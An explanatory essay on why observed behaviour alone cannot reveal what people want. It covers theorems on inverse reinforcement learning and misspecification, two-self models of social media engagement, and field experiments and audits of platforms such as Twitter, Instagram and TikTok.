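Let L be the worst possible regret, and suppose a terrible policy has this regret when the true reward function is R. Take any other policy, and let A be its regret under R. Under R, it earns L − A more than the terrible policy. Under −R, it earns L − A less, so its regret is at least L − A. Since A and L − A add up to L, at least one of them is L/2 or more. Both R and −R fit the behaviour, so the robot cannot rule out either, and any policy it chooses could have a regret of at least L/2.

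This bound concerns the worst case. A robot that assigned a one-in-a-million probability to her hating chocolate would stock the cupboard and expect to do well. But it would need a reason for that probability, which her behaviour doesn't provide.

### Why simple explanations do not help

Scientists face a similar difficulty when they fit a curve to data, since infinitely many curves pass through the same points. They usually prefer the simplest one, a principle known as Occam's razor. If a woman eats chocolate every night, the explanation that she hates it and acts against her own wants sounds contrived, so we might expect a preference for simplicity to rule it out.

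Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward together by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces them both. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs that merely restate the policy. The first combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that follows π regardless of the reward. The second gives a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Under this pair, she eats chocolate because she wants to do exactly what she does. The third reverses both signs, so she gets −1 for whatever she does and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

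All three have short programs. The shortest program for any compatible pair, including the true one, can be turned into a program for her policy by adding a brief instruction to run the planner on the reward function. Another brief instruction, such as "ignore the reward and follow this policy", turns the policy program into a degenerate pair. If the original program has a million bits and each addition takes 100, the degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits. The true pair can therefore be only trivially simpler than the degenerate one, and it may be more complex.

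The sign can also be reversed in a realistic account of a person. Define the negated planner −p as the one that flips the sign of a reward function and then applies p, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Suppose the woman likes chocolate but eats a second bar under stress and enjoys it less than she expects. The negated account fits all her evenings, including the stressful ones, and its program needs only a couple of extra sign changes. But a robot that maximized −R would do as badly as possible by her standards.

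The true pair and the negated pair differ by only a couple of sign changes, and which one is shorter depends on the programming language. Engineers often write programs that minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, and in a language designed for that, the negated pair could be shorter. Even a small difference in length can matter a lot. In the usual way of turning program length into probability, each extra bit halves the probability, so 20 extra bits in the negated pair would favour the true pair by about a million to one.

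Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result depends on the choice of language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Translating between two languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. Their result therefore applies to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as flipping a sign or finding the highest number have short programs. Nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable language in general.

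They also consider other measures of simplicity. Penalizing long running times still leaves degenerate pairs near the minimum. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but would allow pairs that use different degenerate explanations in different situations.

Their claim that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. They argue for it partly from anchoring, a bias in which seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account of a person would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also need a definition of bias, and people disagree about what counts as one. This argument is weaker than the proofs, because an explanation can contain more information than the behaviour and still have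 a shorter program than a bare list of the behaviour, just as a short formula can generate a million digits of pi. The shortest program for the woman's evenings might well include her real wants and habits, but the negated pair would still be nearly as short.

### Normative assumptions

Telling the woman who likes chocolate from the woman who hates it takes more than behaviour and simplicity. It requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what people want or how rational they are that cannot be derived from observation alone. Noisy rationality is one example, and it is enough to rule out the perverse planner.

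*Normative assumptions* gives an everyday example of how such assumptions work. A shopper might offer less for a product because she has just heard a low random number, because the seller has insulted her privately, or because the seller has insulted her on a public broadcast. Her behaviour is the same each time. *Normative assumptions* classes her response to the random number as a bias and her response to the public insult as perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. These verdicts rest on a view about what should matter to people, such as their dignity, and what should not, such as a random number. An observer with a different view could explain the first case as the shopper's preference for paying prices close to numbers she has just heard.

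### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers assume a model of how people choose and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two problems with this. Partial identifiability means that several reward functions fit the same behaviour even if the observer's model is right. Misspecification means that the model is wrong.

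Partial identifiability is sometimes harmless. Suppose the woman can choose between chocolate, fruit and crisps. If she always takes the chocolate and the observer assumes that she acts optimally, the observer can't tell whether she prefers fruit to crisps. If she chooses noisily and takes fruit more often than crisps, the observer can rank all three. Skalse and Abate note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that under noisy rationality, every reward function that fits the full policy ranks all possible policies in the same order, as long as the model of how she chooses is exactly right.

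They then ask what happens if the model is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the functions rank all policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 means the rankings are unrelated. Misjudging the amount of noise does not add to this distance, because it makes the inferred rewards too large or too small without changing how they rank policies. But if the model misjudges how much people discount the future, even slightly, no method based on the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

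Their explanation uses three situations linked in a row, which could be a shop, the woman's kitchen and the end of the evening. Suppose buying chocolate has a reward of −4 because of the price and the queue, and eating it one step later has a reward of 5. She multiplies rewards by 0.90 for each step of delay. Buying is then worth −4 + 0.90 × 5 = 0.5 to her, while going straight home is worth 0, so she tends to buy. An observer who thinks that she multiplies by 0.91 could explain exactly the same behaviour with quite different rewards:

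| | Reward for buying | Reward for eating | Value if she discounts by 0.90 | Value if she discounts by 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Inferred rewards | −90.5 | 100 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

With the inferred rewards and the assumed discount of 0.91, buying is worth 0.5, which matches her behaviour. But if the observer later learns her real discount and uses it with the inferred rewards, buying is worth −0.5, and the observer would advise her to go straight home.

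An observer's wrong belief about what her actions lead to can do the same damage. Suppose she takes chocolates without looking from a box in which half have nuts, and she gets a reward of 1 from either kind. An observer who believes that 60% have nuts could infer a reward of 9 for nuts and −11 for plain, because 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = 1. For her actual box, those rewards average −1, so a robot that used them to help her would take the box away.

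Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the record of someone's behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. If the woman is almost indifferent, choosing chocolate 50.1% of the time and fruit the rest, a few miscounted evenings would reverse her apparent preference, though that may not matter much if she hardly cares. They show that the problem remains even when the observer considers only reward functions of a fixed overall size, because large rewards can cancel out and leave only small differences between the choices.

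These are worst-case results, and one bad reward function is enough to defeat a guarantee. The observer in the shop example could have avoided the error by assuming that nobody minds a queue twenty times as much as in the true reward function. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidates in this way, but point out that the restriction must not exclude the true reward function. They also mention experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors that shrank as the models improved. The theorems are therefore a reason not to trust a model merely because it is nearly right, but they don't show that better models are useless.

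### People whose plans change over time

The standard models usually assume exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same factor for each step of delay. Many psychological studies suggest that hyperbolic discounting, the model behind Alice's detour to the donut shop, describes people better. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) ask how much an observer can learn about such people if the observer knows exactly how they discount and plan.

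Their example is a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and enjoying the results one step after that has a reward of 30. A reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

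Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways of dealing with this reversal. Resolute people keep to the original plan and exercise. Naive people, like Alice, join and then go home. Sophisticated people, like Beth, foresee the change and don't join. Even an observer who has unlimited data and knows which kind of person this is cannot recover enough about the rewards to work out what the person would do if they discounted exponentially. For every reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour under the person's own discounting but has a different best plan under exponential discounting. The result covers nearly all tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps, unless the two forms of discounting agree exactly about the first step.

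This is a problem for anyone who regards the change of plan as a mistake. They would like to keep the person's wants, remove the inconsistency and work out what the person would then choose. The gym-goer's behaviour alone isn't enough for this, even though the observer knows the bias exactly.

### Misjudging which options someone had

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two concludes that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

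To find out which errors of this kind do the most harm, Freedman and colleagues simulated people showing a robot how to cross a grid with patches of lava. They varied which routes the person could take and which routes the robot thought were available. In most trials, the robot's mistake made no difference to how it then behaved. If the best route was available to the person and the robot knew about it, the effects of assuming too many routes and assuming too few cancelled out on average. They prove that the effects cancel whenever the person would pick the same route from the real options as from those the robot assumes, and each mistake is as likely as its reverse.

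The worst case was much worse, and it arises when the robot wrongly believes that the person had a better option and also doesn't know about an option she rejected. Suppose a woman who dislikes sweet things has only chocolate and an even sweeter toffee, and eats the chocolate. A robot that thinks she had chocolate, cheese and crackers concludes that she chose the sweetest option because she loves sweetness. If the robot also knew about the toffee, it would have evidence against that conclusion, because she turned down something sweeter.

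In the simulations, the robot's average loss from errors of this worst kind was nine times its loss when it overestimated the person's options but knew about everything she had rejected. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. They drew most of the sets of options at random, so the figures don't measure how often the worst case would occur with real people and robots. A video platform knows which clips it showed a user, but not which of them she noticed.

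### How people manage it

One reply to the theorem is that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but the theorem applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. The reply therefore shows that usable assumptions exist, but not that behaviour is enough, and people can agree and still be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Nobody has managed to write the shared assumptions down in full, and judging what someone wants, like other social skills, is very hard to program even though it feels easy.

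A second reply is that a machine could learn people's biases from data instead of relying on a programmer's guess. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated people moving around small grids seeking rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation, and half of them also acted somewhat randomly. The researchers trained a neural network to infer how the simulated people planned and what they wanted. They then used the inferred rewards to plan new moves and measured how much of the maximum true reward those moves earned.

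| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that people plan optimally | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning people's biases helped to infer their rewards, but only when the researchers added a normative assumption, either by supplying some known rewards or by starting the network from the assumption that people plan well. Without either, the network predicted behaviour better but was nearly useless for inferring rewards. For people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. A platform that chose between these models by predictive accuracy alone would have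 picked the one that was worse at inferring what users want.

Shah and colleagues tested only simulated people, and their neural network was an imprecise planner. When the simulated people planned perfectly, an exact model of a perfect planner recovered 98% of the reward, compared with about 87% for a planner learned from tasks with known rewards. The team concluded that the lost precision outweighed the benefit of learning biases, at least with the methods of the time.

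Biases can even be informative if the observer knows what they are. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing whether to go near a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't reveal which one she prefers. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which does reveal her preference.

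Evidence about how someone reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is playing confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want money and expect her cards to win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, read his confidence as a sign that he will win, and want to flatter him by losing. Evidence that her decision depended on her cards rather than his confidence would suggest that she wanted money. But an observer looking into her brain would need further assumptions to tell which activity represented the cards and which represented Bob.

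The simplest reply is to ask people what they want, though their answers can be unreliable. *Normative assumptions* points out that training a machine to spot unreliable answers would require examples that someone had labelled as unreliable, and those labels would be human answers too. The theorem also covers speech, because saying "I love chocolate" is an action. A planner that makes people say the opposite of what they want would explain it as well as one that makes them say what they want. The essay suggests first teaching machines to recognize strong emotions, such as regret, and the stories people tell about themselves, then using these to interpret what people say. It admits that the idea is vague and that different cultures would fill in the details differently.

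Still, assuming that people usually mean what they say is much more modest than assuming that they always choose well. If the woman says she loves chocolate, this assumption is enough to dismiss the idea that she secretly hates it. It helps less if she says on Monday that she wants to stop eating chocolate every night and asks for a bar on Tuesday, because she may mean what she says both times.

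## A model of users who choose things they do not want

Someone who swears off chocolate on Monday and asks for a bar on Tuesday may have two sets of wants that alternate. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies this idea to a social media feed. The paper assumes that the platform wants its users to be happy but can observe only what they do.

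The paper opens with a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl, and a host who wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or he may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of his reach. The host could refill a bowl of salad without this worry, but always treating an empty bowl as a request for more may do harm when the bowl holds chips.

### Two selves in one session

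In the model, a user watches clips one after another. Her impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call system 1, reacts only to the current clip. If the clip appeals to it, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise her considered self, or system 2, which looks ahead, decides whether to keep watching. System 2 also decides whether to open the app.

Four numbers describe the feed and the user:

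| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Average value of a clip to the considered self while she still wants to watch | 1.5 |
| W | Value of what she could otherwise do in the time a clip takes | 1 |
| q, or span | Chance after each clip that she still wants more | 0.9 |
| p, or moreishness | Chance that a clip appeals to the impulsive self | 0.5 |

A session has two phases. In the first, she wants to be there. After each clip there is a chance of 1 − q that she has had enough, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) clips on average, and each clip is worth v − W more than her alternative. In the second phase the clips are worth nothing to her considered self, but she can't leave until one fails to appeal to her impulsive self. That takes p/(1 − p) extra clips on average, and each costs her W in lost time. Adding the phases gives

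Expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected value is negative, the considered self foresees this and she never opens the app.

With the example numbers, she watches 10 clips she wants and gains 0.5 from each, then watches one more she doesn't want and loses 1. The session is 11 clips long and worth 4. Now suppose the platform makes the feed more moreish, perhaps by starting each clip automatically, and changes nothing else.

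| Moreishness p | Wanted clips | Unwanted clips | Session length | Value to the considered self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 (if she came) | 0 | 0, because a visit would be worth −4 |

A platform that tested raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 would see sessions grow by 27% and would probably keep the change, even though sessions had lost three quarters of their value to the user. If it kept raising p, sessions would lengthen until p reached 5/6, where they would last 15 clips and be worth nothing to her. Beyond that point she would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the longest sessions are always worth zero. They connect this with heavy users who abruptly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

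### When longer sessions are better

The platform could also have reached an average of 14 clips by finding material that held her considered interest for 13 clips instead of 10, with p still at 0.5. That session would be worth 13 × 0.5 − 1 = 5.5, while the session in the second row of the table, which has the same average length, is worth only 1.

Moreishness isn't always bad for the user, because clips that appeal to impulse may also be better. Suppose a clip's value rises with moreishness, from 1.5 at p = 0 to 1.7 at p = 0.5 and 1.82 at p = 0.8. The session is worth 5, 6 and 4.2 at these three levels. Longer sessions are better for her up to p = 0.5 and worse after that. A platform that maximizes session length would raise p to about 0.9, where she is about to leave.

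Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the user than another available feed, it must either be more moreish than that feed or have a longer span and a lower value per clip. The second case can arise even when the user has no impulsive self. For example, someone who wants to fix a tap may sit through a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have done. If none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing the user's benefit.

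The number of suggestions an app shows at once also matters. Showing more lets the user pick a better clip, but it also makes it more likely that one will tempt her impulsive self. If each suggestion has a 20% chance of doing so, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will. Maximizing engagement therefore tends to favour showing more suggestions than are best for her, though Kleinberg and colleagues construct an exception in which a wary user leaves sooner when she has more to choose from.

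### What a platform could measure

Session length alone cannot separate span from moreishness, so Kleinberg and colleagues look for other evidence. A platform could ask people how satisfied they were after a session and compare their answers with the session's length. Beyond some length, satisfaction falls as sessions get longer if p is greater than q, because the longest sessions consist mostly of unwanted clips, and rises if q is greater. Surveys produce far less data than viewing logs, but a platform could use them to decide how far to trust the logs.

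A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. The difference between that and how long they did stay measures moreishness, but it is a poor target because the platform could reduce it to zero by driving everyone away. Longer sessions combined with fewer people opening the app are another sign of trouble.

Changes to a feed's design can help test whether it is moreish. A reminder to take a break should make little difference to someone who still wants to watch, but it gives someone who is merely hooked a chance to leave. If many people leave at the reminder, the feed is probably moreish. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

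All of these tests depend on an assumption about what a survey answer means or how a reminder affects people. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the design tests rely on the designer's intuition. For example, someone might leave after a reminder only because it annoyed her. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that such assumptions are unavoidable, but these are specific enough for a platform to check them against each other.

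### Evidence from people who limited themselves

The model contains no data, so it can't show how common unwanted use is. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, ran an experiment on this from March to July 2020. They recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't hint at the study's subject. The final sample was 1,933 people. An app on each phone recorded the time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these combined.

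A random 60% of participants could use the app to set daily time limits for themselves. New limits took effect the next day, so people had to set them a day ahead. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% at some point set one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such a limit in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, people who could set limits spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the six apps than people who couldn't, a reduction of 16%. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People whose choices always matched their plans would have no reason to pay to restrict those choices.

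In a separate random draw, the researchers offered a quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit, which Kleinberg and colleagues leave out of their model.

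Their best-known estimate, that self-control problems cause 31% of use, combines the results from the limits and the bonus. Limits reduced use by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. The bonus results imply that every minute of daily use, kept up over the long run, adds about 0.49 minutes through habit. Permanently removing temptation would therefore reduce use by 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 of the original 153 minutes a day.

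The 22 minutes were measured, but the 48 are an estimate that depends on the model of habit. That model predicts that the effect of the limits should grow as old habits fade. Instead, it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week, a conflict that Allcott and colleagues point out. On the other hand, they assumed that the limits removed all temptation, and most of their alternative assumptions give estimates above 31%. They also estimate that self-control problems affect participants very differently, adding less than 10 minutes a day for about a quarter of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

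Participants without limits or payments also underestimated their future time on the apps by about 6 minutes a day, even after a reminder of their recent average. The user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model quits as soon as the app is no longer worth opening, but someone who underestimates her future use could stay past that point.

The loss looks smaller when measured in money, because much of the extra viewing replaces time that people don't value highly either. Allcott and colleagues estimate it at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that their data predate the boom in short videos. They add that the surveys guided participants through setting limits, and that merely offering the feature would probably have had less effect.

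### Is the considered self the true one?

Kleinberg and colleagues call the considered self's preferences the user's "actual" preferences, but they don't argue for this. Their formula gives no weight to anything the impulsive self enjoys. Suppose that each unwanted clip gives the user 0.8 of pleasure at the time, and that this pleasure counts. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 then lowers the value of her session from 4.8 to 4.2, rather than from 4 to 1. If the pleasure is 1.2, the same change raises the value from 5.2 to 5.8. Her behaviour at each value of p is the same under all three valuations.

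People can also be wrong about what they want when they reflect on it. A man may plan to spend his evenings reading serious novels because he likes to think of himself as someone who does, and be ashamed of how much he enjoys football gossip. An observer who sees only how he spends his evenings could conclude either that he wants to read novels and gives in to gossip, or that he wants the gossip and plans to read novels out of snobbery.

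Some results from the phone experiment support this doubt. The limits people set would have cut their earlier phone use by 53 minutes a day, but use of the six apps fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because people overrode their limits when they reached them. They may have given in to temptation again, or they may have been correcting limits that were too strict. Before the experiment, 42% said they used their phones the right amount, and only 5% of those who took the first survey already had an app to limit their use. The limits didn't significantly improve participants' overall well-being, while the payments improved it by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no clear change in happiness or anxiety. Allcott and colleagues say they can't tell whether people who cut back on social media for longer would find peace of mind or miss their friends.

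Still, a plan that someone pays to enforce and keeps for 12 weeks is hard to dismiss as a passing wish to sound virtuous. The experiment also suggests how to avoid always favoring the earlier plan. Some participants had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes before exceeding a limit. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues reason that if temptation fades quickly, a choice made a few minutes ahead will be closer to what the person prefers than one made on the spot. Someone who still wants another half hour of Instagram after the wait may well have changed her mind. The case for favoring a person's plan is strongest when she stands by it before, during and after such a pause, and weak when the only evidence is that she once said in a survey that she should use her phone less.

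The brief proposes a similar test for an app's features. A feature is addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time.

### People who would rather the platform did not exist

People can also use a platform they wish did not exist without a conflict between two selves. Suppose a student's well-being would be 0 if Instagram did not exist, −10 if she and everyone else used it, and −20 if everyone used it except her. She gains 10 by using it, and would gain 10 more if it disappeared. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024).

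They looked for such traps among American college students in the summer of 2023. They first asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else carried on. Next they asked the same question, supposing the researchers had also asked all other participating students at the university to deactivate. Finally they asked what each user would pay, or need to receive, for all participating students to deactivate together. The answers could affect real payments and deactivations, so people had a reason to answer truthfully.

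| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the sample | 371 | 235 |
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

A conventional study would have asked only the first question and concluded that both platforms make their users better off. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to 272 users of navigation apps. On average, these users still wanted to be paid to give up the apps as a group, so a general dislike of technology companies is unlikely to explain the results.

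The amounts are less certain than the pattern. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users the researchers approached agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. The joint deactivation would go ahead only if two thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, which suggests that doubt about reaching the threshold doesn't explain the result.

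A four-week break is also different from abolishing a platform. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform when asked directly. Instagram is the worse trap by this measure, although TikTok is worse when judged by payments. Many TikTok users may want a month off together without wanting the app gone for good.

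Among users who wished the platform didn't exist but stayed, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram. Fewer gave addiction. Bursztyn and colleagues stress that a trap can catch even people with perfect self-control, so their experiment shows a different way that choices can mislead an observer and isn't direct evidence for two selves. The student's choice shows that she prefers using Instagram to being left out, but not whether she is glad it exists. A time limit would help someone who can't stop scrolling, but it might make things worse for her.

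The two problems can reinforce each other. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, fear of missing out would lower W, the value of time away from the app, and so make the app more attractive by comparison. At p = 0.9 and W = 1, the user in the earlier example stayed away. If her friends' presence on the app lowers W to 0.5, a visit is worth (1.5 − 0.5) × 10 − 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so she opens the app and watches 19 clips, nine of which she doesn't want.

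### Teaching the feed

A feed learns from users' impulses, but users can skip tempting clips so that the algorithm stops offering them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when this is worth the effort. In its model, the user's considered self decides whether to start an item, and her impulsive self decides how long to continue. The algorithm tries to maximize how long she engages and learns about her from what she accepts and refuses.

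One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. She listens to the singer for longer, so the algorithm favors the singer. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her per round and the singer 8. If there are too few listeners like her to change what the algorithm plays by default, she has to refuse the singer to show what she wants. She gives up 8 now and gains 2 in every later round.

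Let γ be the weight she gives to the next round relative to this one. Accepting the singer every time is worth 8/(1 − γ), and refusing once and then getting calm music is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which here must be longer than five rounds. In general, it must exceed

r(calm) / [r(calm) − r(singer)]

where r is what each kind of music is worth to her. If the singer were worth 9.5, she would need a horizon of more than 20 rounds. With a shorter horizon, she does best by her own lights to accept the singer every time, and the algorithm never learns that she wanted something else.

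A button that takes a little effort to press can reduce this burden. Suppose that pressing it lowers her payoff by 1 and that the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does. She can press the button to show what she wants and still accept the singer just under half the time, so the first round is worth about 8 × 0.5 − 1 = 3 to her instead of 0. The horizon she needs falls from 5 rounds to 3.5. The effort makes the signal credible because listeners who want the singer have no reason to press the button.

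Shirali's results are purely theoretical. They assume that users know what each item is worth to them, that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves, and that the considered self can veto any item. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the impulsive self acts first, so a hooked user would be watching the next clip before she could refuse it.

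## Two audits of Twitter and X: engagement compared with what users say they want

Kleinberg and colleagues proposed that platforms check their viewing logs against what users report. Two groups of researchers without access to Twitter's internal data have made this kind of comparison on the platform (renamed X in July 2023), using studies called algorithmic audits. They recruited users, copied posts from those users' feeds, and asked them what they wanted to see or what mattered to them in life.

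### The same user with two timelines

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared two timelines for each of 806 American Twitter users. They collected the data in February 2023 and released a preprint later that year. Twitter's ranking algorithm around that time predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and spending at least two minutes on a tweet.

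A browser extension copied the first ten tweets this ranking had chosen for a user, while an overlay hid them from her. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts she followed. She then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order. Users could take part in up to four rounds, and the final data contain 1,730 completed surveys.

For each tweet, users said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it on Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent. They also rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the opposite side, and how it made them feel about people on the left and right.

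Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but perhaps users had chosen to follow emotional accounts. The chronological timeline controls for those choices because it shows what a user would see from the accounts she follows without the ranking. The question about each tweet tests another possibility, that she likes the angriest posts from those accounts best but has no way of asking for more of them.

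### Angrier tweets that users wanted about as much

| Average across users | Chronological | Engagement-based | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | 1.13 | 1.44 | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Share of tweets attacking the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Wants such tweets, all tweets | 0.507 | 0.526 | +0.06 |
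| Wants such tweets, political tweets | 0.519 | 0.465 | −0.18 |

The anger ratings start at 0 for "not at all". In the last two rows, yes counts as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1. The standard deviations measure how much users differed from one another in the chronological timeline.

The ranking increased the share of tweets attacking the other side by more than a third. Readers reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to reduce those three negative emotions, because companies test their rankings for whether people come back. Readers also felt slightly worse about their political opponents, but these were reactions to single tweets, and detecting a lasting change in attitudes takes a field experiment.

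Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based timeline. By the usual reading of revealed preference, they prefer it. When asked, however, users rated it only very slightly higher overall than the chronological timeline, and they rated its political tweets lower. The overall advantage presumably came from non-political tweets.

The gap for political tweets is real but small. Changing about five in every hundred answers from yes to indifferent would lower the average from 0.519 to 0.465. Users still said yes to the ranked political tweets much more often than no. The result is evidence that extra engagement did not bring extra satisfaction, but weaker evidence that users disliked what they saw.

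The timelines differed in their sources as well as in how much anger they contained. The engagement-based timeline had more tweets from accounts the user did not follow and fewer from news outlets, which post often and so take up more of a chronological timeline. Some users may have preferred the political tweets in the chronological timeline because those tweets came from newspapers they had chosen to follow.

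Elon Musk's ownership of the company also complicates the comparison. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the same data using equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning participants. His account appeared in the chronological timelines of 94 of these 376 people and in the engagement-based timelines of 179. During the study, the news site Platformer alleged that Twitter had altered its code to boost Musk's tweets, which he denied.

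Efstratiou and colleagues also found that right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the engagement-based timeline, whichever party the user supported. The gain disappeared once they controlled for the accounts' verification status, how agitating their posts were, and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted them. About 77% of the original participants leaned left, so the extra right-leaning accounts could explain part of their lower satisfaction with political tweets. A ranking can differ from what users say they want because it is based on wrong inferences from their behaviour, or because of other decisions the company has made.

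### Ranking the tweets by users' answers

Milli and colleagues then tested a Twitter timeline ranked by stated preference. From the roughly 20 tweets each user had judged, they kept the ten that user most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this timeline expressed less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in the engagement-based one, and they made readers happier.

Almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents, and almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Suppose a left-leaning user has four hostile tweets in her pool, two attacking Republicans and two attacking Democrats. If she says she wants to see the attacks on Republicans but not the attacks on Democrats, ranking by her answers halves the hostility and leaves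 only attacks on Republicans.

This result conflicts with the idea that favouring one's own group is an impulse that people would correct on reflection. Earlier work on Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues had fitted that idea. When they defined groups by race or religion, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that loyalty to a political side may be more deliberate. In the model of two selves, the considered self may also want a feed it agrees with.

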